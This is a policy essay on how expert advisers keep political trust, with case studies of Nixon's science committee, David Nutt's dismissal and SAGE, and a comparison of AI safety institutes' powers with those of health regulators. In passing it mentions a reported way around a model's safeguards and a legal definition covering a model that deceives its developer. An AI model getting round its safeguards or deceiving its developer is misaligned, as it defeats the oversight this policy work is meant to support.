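Advisers who lose ministers' trust hear about decisions later. Suppose a government is considering putting a chatbot in its job centres. A tester whom ministers trust would learn of the plan while the contract was still a draft, and could ask for a safety test before anyone signed it. Without that trust, the tester would learn of the contract from a newspaper, by which time any bad finding would look like an attack on the government.

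Trust also lets leaders ask questions that might make them look foolish. In 2020 Patrick Vallance, Britain's chief scientific adviser, often had to explain the same idea to Prime Minister Boris Johnson several times. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the second report of Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic, quotes private notes in which Vallance described Johnson as "clearly bamboozled" at a meeting on schools. If a newspaper had printed those notes the next morning, Johnson would probably have asked fewer questions and understood less.

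A leader who relies on an adviser has a reason to defend the adviser's budget. The UK AI institute received an extra £120 million in October 2026, while the prime minister was promoting its work abroad, although the timing may be a coincidence.

An adviser can lose this trust by disagreeing with a leader in public or by leaking. Suspicion of outside loyalty can be enough, as it apparently was for Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic. A rival can also displace an adviser who has done nothing wrong. On 20 September 2020 Johnson held what officials called a "challenge" meeting with scientists who disagreed with the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the British government's expert group for crises. Leaders should hear more than one view, but this also lets them pick the experts who give the answer they want.

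### Reputation with several audiences

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has the best-known theory of how government bodies survive such changes in officials' attitudes. *Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2012) defines an organisation's reputation as a set of beliefs about its capacities, intentions, history and mission. Several audiences hold these beliefs, and they may disagree. For example, a legislator may think an agency is competent while the companies it inspects think it is slow.

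In a 2001 history of American agencies, Carpenter asked why politicians sometimes let officials do things the politicians would not have chosen. One of his examples is the Post Office, which in the early twentieth century won permission to run savings banks and deliver parcels, although bankers and private delivery companies objected. The department's leaders had gained autonomy because farmers and moral reformers valued what it already did for them, and members of Congress did not want to offend so many different voters by overruling the department.

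The theory predicts that an advisory body known to only one sponsor can act freely only while that sponsor approves, because nobody else will complain if the sponsor closes it. Its staff know this, so they have a reason to write what the sponsor wants to read. Once a quarrel has started, it is too late for them to win support elsewhere, because other audiences need time to find the body useful.

Such autonomy raises a democratic objection. *Reputation and Public Administration* treats reputation as fundamental to the role of agencies in a democracy, but *Reputation-Sourced Authority and the Prospect of Unchecked Bureaucratic Power* (2021) warns that it can weaken elected politicians' control. Politicians who try to check a well-regarded agency have to contend with its reputation and the audiences that defend it. This worry is more serious for a large agency that can ban products than for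 30 testers with no power to give orders. But the institutes' audiences also include AI companies, and an institute that survives because those companies like it depends on them instead of on political sponsors.

### Eisenhower's scientists under Nixon

President Eisenhower created the President's Science Advisory Committee in November 1957, weeks after the Soviet Union launched the first satellites. He moved an existing group of scientists into the White House and gave it direct access to him. *Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) explains that the committee and the president's science adviser were supposed to provide a check on the sometimes self-serving advice of government departments. When the Air Force wanted a new weapon, the president could ask physicists who had nothing to gain from building it. Eisenhower also relied on the committee in pursuing arms control, and it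 gained a standing that few advisory bodies have had.

It lost that standing under President Nixon, largely over two programmes. The first was a supersonic airliner that the government was helping to pay for. In March 1969 the physicist Richard Garwin led a confidential review for Nixon, which recommended ending government support. Nixon continued the programme and kept the report secret. On 3 April 1970 his science adviser, Lee DuBridge, wrote to Congressman Henry Reuss that it would be "unfortunate" to leave the impression that the report was "highly critical". Primack and von Hippel concluded that DuBridge evidently meant to deceive Reuss about the report. Garwin testified against the airliner in Congress, which stopped funding it in March 1971.

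The second was a defence against nuclear missiles. In March 1968 Garwin and another physicist, Hans Bethe, published an article about it in *Scientific American*. In *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"*, Garwin describes the article as a public summary of their work on the committee's panels. When Nixon asked Congress in early 1969 to fund his own version, called Safeguard, several past and present committee members and consultants publicly opposed it, "ostensibly speaking as private citizens", according to *In War and Peace* (Stever, 2002). That August the Senate came within one vote of stopping Safeguard.

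On 26 January 1973 the White House announced that it would disband the committee and abolish the science adviser's post and the office that supported it. Physics Today's *White House science advice rerouted through new channels* reported that some of the adviser's duties would pass to Guyford Stever, who already ran the National Science Foundation full-time. Congress could have vetoed the reorganisation before it took effect on 1 July, but did not.

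The abolition probably had other causes besides the public opposition. Stever calls the opposition "an immediate reason", and the abolition came almost four years after the worst of the arguments. Nixon was also shrinking the White House after his re-election, and the plan that abolished the committee also closed offices for space policy and emergency preparedness. The committee had lost its influence long before 1973, since Nixon had already ignored and hidden the airliner report.

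Congress's failure to save the committee fits Carpenter's theory. Some of the committee's members were well known in Congress, but the committee had worked in confidence for the president. Legislators who used Garwin's testimony in 1970 had not been able to read the report he wrote for Nixon, so they had reason to value Garwin but less reason to fight for the committee. In 1976 Congress created a new White House science office by statute, but the president did not again have a committee of outside scientists reporting directly to him until 1990.

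### The dismissal of David Nutt

Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs had the legal protection that Eisenhower's committee lacked. A 1971 act established the council and requires ministers to consult it before they change the controls on a drug, though they may reject its advice. In early 2009 the home secretary, Jacqui Smith, moved cannabis into a stricter legal class against the council's advice, citing pressure from the police and "public concern", according to WSWS's *Britain* (2009), a report on a socialist news site.

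David Nutt, an expert on how drugs affect the brain, chaired the council. He had annoyed Smith with an article comparing the risks of ecstasy and horse riding, and she warned him not to start a public debate on drugs policy. In late October the press reported a lecture in which he called the danger of psychosis from cannabis "relatively small" and criticised Smith's use of the evidence. Corbyn (*Nutt sacked by Home Secretary*, 2009) reported on 30 October that Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, had "lost confidence" in Nutt's advice and dismissed him. In his letter, Johnson complained of public confusion between scientific advice and policy.

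A spokesman for the prime minister defended Nutt's dismissal by citing an "important principle". According to *British Drug Advisor Nutt Fired for Heresy*, an article on a campaign site, the principle was that advisers should advise ministers but not speak out against the decisions ministers then make.

In a letter quoted in the Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Prof David Nutt sacked from Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs*, Johnson called the comparison between ecstasy and horse riding "a political rather than a scientific point". He reasonably distinguished evidence from policy, but the comparison was probably both scientific and political. Scientists can measure whether ecstasy kills more people than riding does, while only politicians can decide whether the law should treat the two alike.

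Nutt's offence seems to have been arguing with ministers about what they did with the evidence, rather than the finding itself. The government's chief scientific adviser, John Beddington, also said publicly that cannabis was less harmful than alcohol and tobacco, and called the evidence "absolutely clear cut", but he kept his job.

Les King, a chemist, was the first council member to resign, and he accused Johnson of denying Nutt's right to free speech, according to The Times' *Scientists Quit Government Drugs Body Over David Nutt Sacking* (2009). A second member left the same day. The other 28 were due to meet on 10 November, as Corbyn (2009) reported in *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal*, and three more then resigned. One of them, Simon Campbell, had written to Johnson late at night. In *Scientific advisors lash out at the government*, he wondered what Johnson thought trust meant and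 complained that the BBC had the news by the time he got home.

These resignations had some force because the law then required the council to include specialists in certain fields. When its veterinary member resigned in March 2010, while ministers were preparing to ban a new drug, the council briefly lacked a required member, which cast doubt on whether ministers could lawfully proceed. Parliament removed the requirement in 2011, so later members cannot create the same legal doubt by resigning.

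### The principles of 2010

More than 50 senior scientists proposed principles to protect independent advice, according to Cannabis NI's *Three more members of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs*. The government promised to consult on its own version, but its draft asked ministers and advisers to work towards a "shared position". Scientists objected because an adviser who has to agree with the minister is of little use. The BMJ covered the dispute in *Scientists protest against proposals on advisory group membership*.

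The final text, published in March 2010, dropped that phrase. Under it, ministers should respect advisers' academic freedom, wait until advice is published before rejecting it, and explain publicly why they rejected it. Advisers must accept that governments may decide on other grounds, but they may discuss their advice in public even when it conflicts with policy. Neither side should act to undermine mutual trust.

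In a statement issued by the Science Media Centre, Nutt replied that trust is a two-way process and that ministers cannot impose it. He thought the government's own statements on cannabis and ecstasy over the previous two years had broken the rule. A minister who thinks an adviser has undermined trust can dismiss the adviser, but an adviser who thinks the same of a minister can only complain or resign.

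Nutt lost his post, but the council survived under a new chair. It is harder to say whether the council lost influence, because ministers had overruled it before they dismissed him and have done so since, for example when they banned the stimulant khat in 2014. Nutt founded an independent committee on drugs and went on publishing, so he may have reached more of the public after his dismissal than before.

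### SAGE and the ministers who followed the science

SAGE had a different problem in spring 2020. Ministers claimed to be following its advice so closely that the public could hardly tell who was making the decisions. Vallance and England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, co-chaired its meetings and took its advice to the prime minister.

The advice changed quickly that March. On 5 March, according to *Thirteenth meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020), the group found "no scientific grounds to move away from containment". It also thought the data supported telling people with symptoms and their families, within one to two weeks, to stay at home. Eight days later, according to *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020), members had realised that their data were five to seven days old and that Britain had more cases than they had expected. They wanted household isolation soon.

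At the same meeting, SAGE unanimously agreed that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak, according to *SAGE 15 minutes*. The forecast had some merit, since Britain did have a second wave that autumn, but it gave ministers little idea of how many lives suppression might save in the meantime. The BBC reported that Vallance later said scientists had been "wrong" to think they could adjust restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave over the summer.

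Johnson introduced voluntary restrictions on 16 March and a compulsory lockdown on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). Modelling suggests that this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July. The inquiry mainly blamed the UK's four governments, which had been slow to see the danger.

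Some evidence suggests that the scientists also limited their work to what they guessed politicians would accept. John Edmunds, who sat on SAGE's modelling group, told the inquiry that the group had spent too little time on lockdowns in early March. He had been unsure whether politicians would accept anything so drastic. He did not describe any minister telling the group not to study lockdowns.

It's debatable whether this happened because the modellers were too close to ministers or too far away. Hallett thinks the government should have explained its aims better. Vallance and Whitty were careful not to tell SAGE what ministers said in private, so most members had little chance to find out if their guess was right. From December 2020 the head of the government's Covid-19 Taskforce attended SAGE, which gave the scientists a better idea of the policies ministers might consider. That probably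 saved work, but it could also have led them to drop unpopular options sooner. Advisers can avoid this by examining such options anyway and leaving ministers to reject them.

Ministers used a version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the government's 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April. Vallance and Whitty often stood beside them. Whitty told the inquiry that the phrase was potentially misleading, because ministers rightly considered economic and social effects too. Hallett found that the phrase obscured ministers' responsibility for their own decisions and might have contributed to the abuse that some scientists received.

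The public also couldn't check which scientific advice ministers were following, because the government's established practice was to withhold SAGE's minutes until an emergency was over. In April the press revealed that Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, had attended some meetings. *SAGE 13 minutes* (2020) notes that government officials were allowed to attend and explain the context of the government's work, and nobody has shown that Cummings changed the advice. But the secrecy made it hard to dispel the suspicion that he had. David King, a former chief scientific adviser, set up a rival group, Independent SAGE, which gave its advice openly.

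On 29 May the government published the minutes of all SAGE meetings to date, and after that it usually released new minutes within two weeks. This made it easier to see when ministers were ignoring the group. The BBC reported the inquiry's finding that the government had taken no scientific advice when it devised its August scheme to subsidise restaurant meals. On 21 September SAGE put a short lockdown, or "circuit breaker", at the top of a list of measures for the government to consider. Johnson decided against one. The public learned that he had gone against SAGE's advice when the minutes came out on 12 October, and the leader of the opposition called for a circuit breaker the next day.

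In *The UK Covid Inquiry has laid bare*, Pagel reads Hallett's report as a record of ministers who played down SAGE's advice or failed to believe it. That reading fits autumn 2020 better than early March, when ministers and scientists shared some of the same mistakes. SAGE survived, and both of its chairs kept their posts. It lost some of its influence that autumn, but only temporarily, since Johnson announced a second lockdown at the end of October.

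### Frank in private, silent in public

Many officials would conclude from these cases that advisers should say what they like to ministers in private and nothing in public. This lets leaders think aloud, lets advisers deliver bad news without humiliating anyone, and makes it clear to voters that the minister made the decision. Nixon might have kept his science committee longer if its members had followed this rule.

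But the rule works only if leaders describe the advice honestly. DuBridge told Reuss that the airliner report was not highly critical, and Congress would have been left with a false impression if Garwin had stayed silent. In spring 2020, Vallance and Whitty said little against ministers' claim to be "following the science", and many people came to hold scientists responsible for decisions that ministers had made.

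Advisers who stay silent can also lose the public's trust, and other scientists can't correct work they haven't seen. In an open letter on 14 March 2020, more than 200 scientists at British universities called for stronger measures, but they could not read the evidence for the plan they were opposing. Edmunds told the inquiry that secrecy leads to speculation and then to distrust. People are less likely to obey rules if they suspect that the government is hiding the reasons.

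Publishing advice can also harm the advisers. Some SAGE members needed counselling and security advice after their work became public, according to openDemocracy's *Publishing SAGE advice led to abuse of scientists, Covid inquiry told*. Whitty supported publishing the advice by default but worried about naming the people who gave it. A government could address that concern by publishing the findings at once and naming the advisers later, or only with their consent.

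A better rule would have advisers publish their findings on a fixed timetable and correct anyone who misstated them, including ministers. Advisers would keep private discussions private and leave the choice of policy to the minister, and an adviser who wanted to campaign against a policy could resign first. The fixed timetable would make it harder for a minister to treat publication as disloyalty, because the report would have come out that day anyway.

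SAGE's later record gives this rule some support. The government had published 684 of SAGE's papers and minutes by 30 April 2021, according to the UK Government's *Government response to Science and Technology Committee report*, and SAGE's chairs still had regular access to the prime minister. But the case was unusual because Johnson could hardly have dismissed his two best-known scientists during a pandemic, and a less famous adviser might have been less secure.

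The Government Office for Science, which supports SAGE, argued in its submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that there could be no real argument against full transparency once people understood that SAGE only advises. Hallett recommended that governments routinely publish technical advice in an emergency, with exceptions for matters such as national security. The UK Government (2026) was more cautious, saying that SAGE papers would appear "as and when appropriate" and that the government of the day would weigh the risks, including public opinion. Ministers could therefore keep the advice secret again in the next emergency while claiming to follow it.

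### Audiences for the AI institutes

Carpenter's theory fits the US institute's escape from the job cuts of early 2025, when members of Congress and technology companies spoke up for it. But White House officials have since stopped most of the publishing that could win it more supporters. If its leaders now work mainly in confidence for the White House, the institute will look increasingly like Nixon's science committee in 1973. Members of Congress will find the institute easier to defend if they can point to reports that helped a hospital or a bank in their state. The bipartisan letters of 2026 suggest that it still has supporters in Congress, although the letters have not restored publication.

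The UK institute has more audiences, so a minister who silenced it would probably face complaints from the security specialists who use its findings, the foreign governments that want its help, and the AI companies that know its staff.

The institute's greater danger may be the one SAGE faced in spring 2020. Andy Burnham has quoted the institute's warnings in public, and he wants its help with the Manchester Compact. If he presents the compact as simply what its testers recommended, people who dislike it will start to distrust the tests. Jade Leung's two posts had already blurred the line between evidence and policy. The institute could help by saying publicly which parts of a policy rest on its evidence and which are Burnham's own choices.

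Its staff could also make the mistake Edmunds described. If they assume that ministers would never delay a popular AI product, they may not study what a delay would achieve. A yearly list of the questions they considered but did not study would give outsiders a chance to notice such gaps.

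## How AI safety institutes' powers compare with those of public health agencies

A drug company has to let inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) into its factory even if its managers distrust them. An AI safety institute has no right to enter an AI company or examine its models, so it depends much more on goodwill. Health agencies still have less power of their own than this contrast suggests. Some rely on voluntary reports, and many of the strongest health powers legally belong to a minister. Overlooking these limits can make public health look like an obvious model for people who want stronger AI testing.

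The FDA regulates medicines, vaccines and most food. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks diseases in the United States and advises on preventing them, and the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) does similar work in England. Both countries also have committees of outside experts on vaccines, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) in the United States and the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI) in the UK.

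| Power | US health bodies | English health bodies | US and UK AI institutes | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | The FDA can demand drug makers' records (Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, section 704). The CDC has no general power | Doctors must report listed diseases to councils, and laboratories must report listed germs to UKHSA (Health Protection (Notification) Regulations 2010) | None | It can demand documents (AI Act, article 91) |
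| Entering premises | The FDA can inspect drug factories (section 704). The CDC can inspect laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs (Bioterrorism Act of 2002) | Council officers can enter premises (Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984) | None | It can demand access to a general-purpose model, which does not include entry to the company's offices (article 92) |
| Holding back a product | New drugs need FDA approval (section 505) | Medicines need a licence from a separate regulator (Human Medicines Regulations 2012) | None | It can restrict or withdraw a model, but companies need no approval before release (article 93) |
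| Ordering emergency measures | The Health Secretary can act against the spread of disease (Public Health Service Act, section 361), largely through the CDC | Ministers can make regulations and magistrates can make orders (1984 act) | None | It can require a company to reduce a serious risk (article 93) |
| Making advice binding | ACIP's recommendations trigger free vaccines and insurance coverage (Social Security Act, section 1928, and Affordable Care Act) | The health secretary must carry out certain JCVI recommendations (Health Protection (Vaccination) Regulations 2009) | None | Alerts from its scientific panel can start an investigation but do not bind it (article 90) |
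| Publishing | The Health Secretary must publish weekly health reports (Public Health Service Act, section 310). The FDA can warn of imminent dangers (Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, section 705) | A code of practice governs official statistics (Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007) | No law requires or protects it | It must publish a list of models that pose systemic risk (article 52) |

### Why the CDC has to ask for data

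The CDC "relies almost entirely on voluntary reporting", according to CDC's *Public Health Data Authority*. State law requires a doctor who diagnoses measles to tell the state or local health department. The department then removes the patient's identity and passes the case to the CDC, but the CDC has no general power to make the department report it.

Congress filled part of this gap during the Covid pandemic. The Congressional Research Service's *Tracking COVID-19* explains that a 2020 law let the Health Secretary require laboratories to report data. The power belonged to the Secretary, not the CDC, and ended with the emergency in 2023. Digital Health Insights noted that hospitals then had to report weekly instead of daily.

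Rochelle Walensky, the CDC's director for much of the pandemic, repeatedly asked Congress for the power to collect data. Her successor, Mandy Cohen, tried to improve data sharing by agreement. Roll Call's *CDC moves forward on data sharing without Congress* (2024) quotes her as saying of the new data standards, "We don't need Congress or more money."

Voluntary reporting can work quite well. Hospitals can send health departments anonymous records of patients' symptoms, which may reveal an outbreak before doctors confirm any cases. Only 13 jurisdictions require this, but Pew Charitable Trusts' *State Public Health Data Reporting Policies and Practices Vary Widely* (2024) found that participation was widespread. Hospitals usually have little to fear from sharing such records, and Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, reduces payments to hospitals that fail its data reporting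 rules.

An AI company takes a greater risk when it shares an unreleased model, because testers might find a fault that delays the launch. A government could still copy Medicare's approach by buying AI only from companies that let its institute test their models. This condition would matter most to companies that want large government contracts.

The CDC's legal basis also resembles that of an AI institute in some ways. Sekar (2024), in *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)*, explains that no single statute defines the agency's mission, structure and programmes. Congress put the director's job into law only in December 2022, 76 years after the agency began. This history is not unusual, since one analysis that Sekar cites found that executive action created 40% of the federal agencies established between 1946 and 1995. But the CDC has many laws covering particular programmes, while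 the US AI institute has none of its own.

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) has a stronger right to information than the UK AI institute because English laboratories must report certain germs directly to it. Otherwise the two are in much the same position. UKHSA is an executive agency of the health department, so it has its own chief executive and budget but legally remains part of the department. Ministers created it in 2021 without an act of Parliament.

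### Factories, approvals and recalls

Among public health agencies, the FDA has the powers closest to those people usually imagine when they ask for an "FDA for AI". A company may not sell a new drug until the agency has approved it, and must provide the evidence that the drug is safe and effective. If the company refuses an inspection, the law treats the factory's drugs as adulterated, which makes selling them illegal. The FDA can also request records without visiting. According to the FDA Law Blog, companies must comply with those requests but may refuse a remote inspection by live video.

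But the FDA cannot order a company to recall most drugs. MedShadow's *Drug Recalls in America* describes recalls as voluntary, although the agency can go to court if a company refuses. In 2018 Congress let the FDA order recalls of controlled substances, such as opioids, according to Pink Sheet's *The Quality Lowdown*. A different law allows recall orders for vaccines and other biological products. A House bill would extend the power to all drugs, but Congress Docket's *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026* (2026) shows no progress since the bill was introduced in March.

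Companies nevertheless recall drugs often. FDA's *Office of Compliance Annual Report 2025* counts 321 recall events that year, covering 755 products. A company that refuses a recall risks a court case, seizure of its inventory and a public warning naming it, so it usually has good reason to agree. An AI company that ignores a government tester's request faces none of these threats from the tester.

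Even the FDA's powers legally belong mostly to the Health Secretary, who delegates them to the agency. The law forbids the Secretary to delegate one of the most drastic, the power to suspend a drug's approval immediately because of an imminent hazard. In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) licenses medicines on behalf of ministers, who are formally the licensing authority.

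### Emergency orders

American quarantine law also gives its powers to the Health Secretary. The CDC administers rules that let its director detain travellers with certain diseases or order the disinfection of contaminated goods. The president decides by executive order which diseases justify detention, and a 2021 order added measles.

In September 2020, the CDC used the same law to stop landlords from evicting many tenants who could not pay their rent. It argued that evicted people would move into crowded homes and spread COVID-19. The Supreme Court rejected this use in August 2021 because the statute's examples, such as fumigation and pest extermination, stop disease much more directly. A court could similarly reject an attempt to apply an old security law to AI.

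England divides emergency powers between ministers, councils and courts. Ministers used the 1984 act to make the first Covid lockdown enforceable. If an infectious patient refuses to isolate, a council has to ask a magistrate for an order. UKHSA's experts may supply the evidence in both cases, but they cannot impose a lockdown or issue the order.

### How advice acquires legal force

CDC guidelines are generally not binding, but Congress has given legal effect to some of the recommendations of ACIP, the agency's vaccine advisory committee. ACIP decides which vaccines the Vaccines for Children programme provides free to children who are uninsured, poor or otherwise eligible. The programme spent $5.54 billion in the 2022 fiscal year, according to Sekar. Once the CDC's director adopts an ACIP recommendation, private insurers also have to cover the vaccine without charging patients.

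The statutes specify what the government and insurers must do once the committee makes a recommendation, so the committee itself gives no orders. Congress could do the same for AI by forbidding federal agencies to buy a model until the US institute had recommended it for the intended use. This would give the institute influence over companies without making it a regulator.

This method also gives politicians more reason to control the advisers. The Health Secretary appoints ACIP's members, and in 2025 dismissed all of them. That same year, in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*, the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement for a different health panel whose recommendations also oblige insurers to pay. It did so because the Secretary could remove the panel's members at will and review their recommendations before they took effect. If an AI institute's advice bound companies in this way, its advisers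 would probably need similar supervision.

In England, the 2009 regulations bind the minister. The health secretary has to arrange, so far as is reasonably practicable, for the JCVI's recommendation to take effect if it meets four conditions:

- It concerns a national vaccination programme.
- It answers a question that the health secretary referred to the committee.
- It rests on an assessment showing that the vaccination would be cost-effective.
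- It does not concern vaccination for travel or work.

The minister therefore controls which questions can lead to a binding answer. The condition on cost can also delay a programme. In 2014 the JCVI recommended vaccinating babies against meningitis B only if the government could buy the vaccine at a low enough price, and vaccination did not begin until September 2015.

The regulations do not stop ministers from going further than the committee recommends. In September 2021 the JCVI declined to recommend Covid vaccination for all healthy children aged 12 to 15, because it thought the health benefit was too small. Ministers asked the UK's chief medical officers to consider wider effects, such as missed schooling, and then offered the vaccine.

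A similar rule for AI could apply when a minister asked the UK institute whether a chatbot was safe enough for job centres. If the institute recommended affordable changes, the minister would have to make them before using the chatbot. The rule would cover only a few decisions, and a minister who feared the answer could avoid the duty by not asking. But it would make the institute's advice harder to ignore without giving the institute control over private companies.

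### Publishing a warning

American law requires the Health Secretary to publish weekly reports on the nation's health. The CDC's *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report* is the best-known publication of this kind. In January 2025 the new administration paused health agencies' public communications, and two weekly issues did not appear. A duty to publish therefore does not guarantee publication, but missed issues are easy to notice. The US AI institute has no regular publication schedule, so when it publishes nothing for a month, outsiders cannot tell whether it has finished no reports or officials are withholding them.

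In Britain, the code for official statistics leaves the content and timing of releases to statisticians, which makes it harder for a minister to delay an awkward figure. The code does not cover every health warning, and it is not well suited to AI test results. Still, the UK institute could adopt the code's rule on timing without a new law.

### A contaminated medicine

By May 2023 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had linked contaminated eye drops from an Indian factory to 81 patients in 18 states, of whom 14 lost vision and four died.

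State laws require doctors or laboratories to report certain infections to health departments, which can then ask the CDC to help find the cause. A company that learns of bacterial contamination in its approved drug must tell the FDA within three working days. These drops were over-the-counter artificial tears, which companies can sell under general rules without individual approval, so the three-day rule did not apply. Sellers of such products must still report serious side effects.

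The FDA had not had to approve the artificial tears, but it could block further imports. It did so in January 2023, partly because the manufacturer had responded inadequately to a request for records. The block did not remove bottles already in American shops and homes. The manufacturer recalled the drops voluntarily in early February, on the FDA's recommendation. At a later House hearing, a congressman asked the FDA's drug chief, Patrizia Cavazzoni, about contaminated eye drops. She said the agency lacked the authority to order recalls, according to Coalition for Prosperous America's *FDA official laments to Congress*.

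The CDC alerted doctors nationwide at the start of February, and the FDA told the public not to use the drops. Both warnings named the product, and the agencies did not need the manufacturer's consent to issue them.

England would divide the work differently. UKHSA would investigate the infections and could warn hospitals, as it did in December 2023 about contaminated eye gels. The MHRA would deal with the manufacturer and could require it to withdraw a dangerous medicine.

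### A model that helps intruders

The US government faced a comparable decision in June 2026, when it learned of a possible way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials feared that users could use the model to find flaws in software and write code to exploit them.

No federal law required Anthropic or anyone else to report the problem. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. But that term mostly covers actual harm or a model that deceives its developer, so it would probably not cover a newly discovered trick that had harmed nobody.

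Officials knew about the model before its release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the US government and the UK institute had helped test the model's safeguards in the preceding weeks. This testing was voluntary. The AI Security Institute lists early access to models among its resources, alongside money and computing power.

Neither institute could stop a model's release. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

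The Commerce Department uses such "is-informed" letters to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies this letter's two legal grounds as a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about goods that might reach foreign military-intelligence services. In the letter, seen by Reuters (2026), Lutnick mentioned China and Russia, but the restriction covered foreigners from every country.

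Mayer Brown found this use of the law unprecedented. The department had advised companies since 2009 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no source code or technology. A bill then before Congress would have let the department control remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The dispute resembles the one over the CDC's eviction ban, where officials also used an old power for a purpose that lawmakers probably had not imagined when they granted it.

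The government also acted without the wider review it uses for ordinary export licences. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters did not need that review (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the US AI institute's job.

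Kessler's answer gives the institute a larger role than other accounts do. Transformer found that the institute's tests had little influence on the order. Both can be true if officials had the results but did not rely on them much. Kessler did not say that the institute had recommended the order.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

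The FDA routinely posts its warning letters to companies online, but the government did not publish the letter containing its order to Anthropic. Anthropic announced the order itself, saying that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem and that other public models could find the same flaws. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, outsiders could read the legal reasoning only after Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) criticizes private orders for leaving the public "in the dark" about the threat.

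The president's June executive order does provide for one kind of warning. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) tells the Treasury Secretary to form a clearinghouse with other agencies and willing companies to check software flaws and coordinate the distribution of fixes. The clearinghouse could protect a hospital whose software has a flaw that an AI model has found, though it would not necessarily tell the hospital which model found it.

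The export controls have also put some pressure on companies to cooperate with the voluntary system. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate under the executive order. The threat of court action supports voluntary drug recalls in a similar way. But AI companies have to guess what will lead to a letter because, unlike drug companies, they have no written rules to check.

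### The EU AI Office and its scientific panel

The European Union's AI Office has powers that the British and American institutes lack. It can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models and fine them for refusing. It can also evaluate a model by using it remotely or examining its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most of the duties on developers began in August 2025, but the Office could enforce them only from August 2026, so there is little evidence of how it uses its powers.

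In the Fable case, Anthropic would still not have needed permission to release the model in Europe. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce major risks and to report serious incidents. A trick that had not yet caused harm might not count as an incident, but the Office could investigate before any harm occurred, and any order would be based on a law written for AI.

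The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who may not work for AI developers or take instructions from anyone. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the Office a "qualified alert". The Office may then demand information or test the model, but does not have to. An alert has less legal force than a JCVI recommendation, but it gives outside experts a formal way to raise a danger that officials have missed or would rather avoid.

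The Office is not independent of its political sponsor. The Act defines it as a function of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and formally gives the enforcement powers to the Commission, so the commissioners could decide not to act against a powerful American company during a trade dispute. The Act also gives the Office little to enforce if a developer keeps a model off the European market, as Anthropic did when it first limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations.

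### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. It would make government reviews mandatory but assign them to the National Security Agency (NSA) rather than the US AI institute. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules with the NSA and the Defense Department.

According to MeriTalk, developers would have to submit a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial change. They would also have to hand over information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension.

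The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. That deadline fits Gottheimer's statement, quoted in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, that the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation".

American drug law once worked similarly. Under the 1938 act, a company could usually sell a new drug if the FDA had not objected within 60 days. When a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in 1960, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. Doctors then discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the law to require FDA approval before a new drug could be sold. An NSA reviewer with doubts about a model would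 have only one extension, unless the Commerce Department's rules let the agency treat an incomplete submission as never having started the review period.

The bill would have given the government a clear legal basis for delaying Fable 5's release, but it would not have made the reviewers independent. The president chooses the NSA's director, and an administration could use demanding recommendations to hold back a company it disliked. The NSA also works largely in secret, so the public might hear of a failed review only from the developer.

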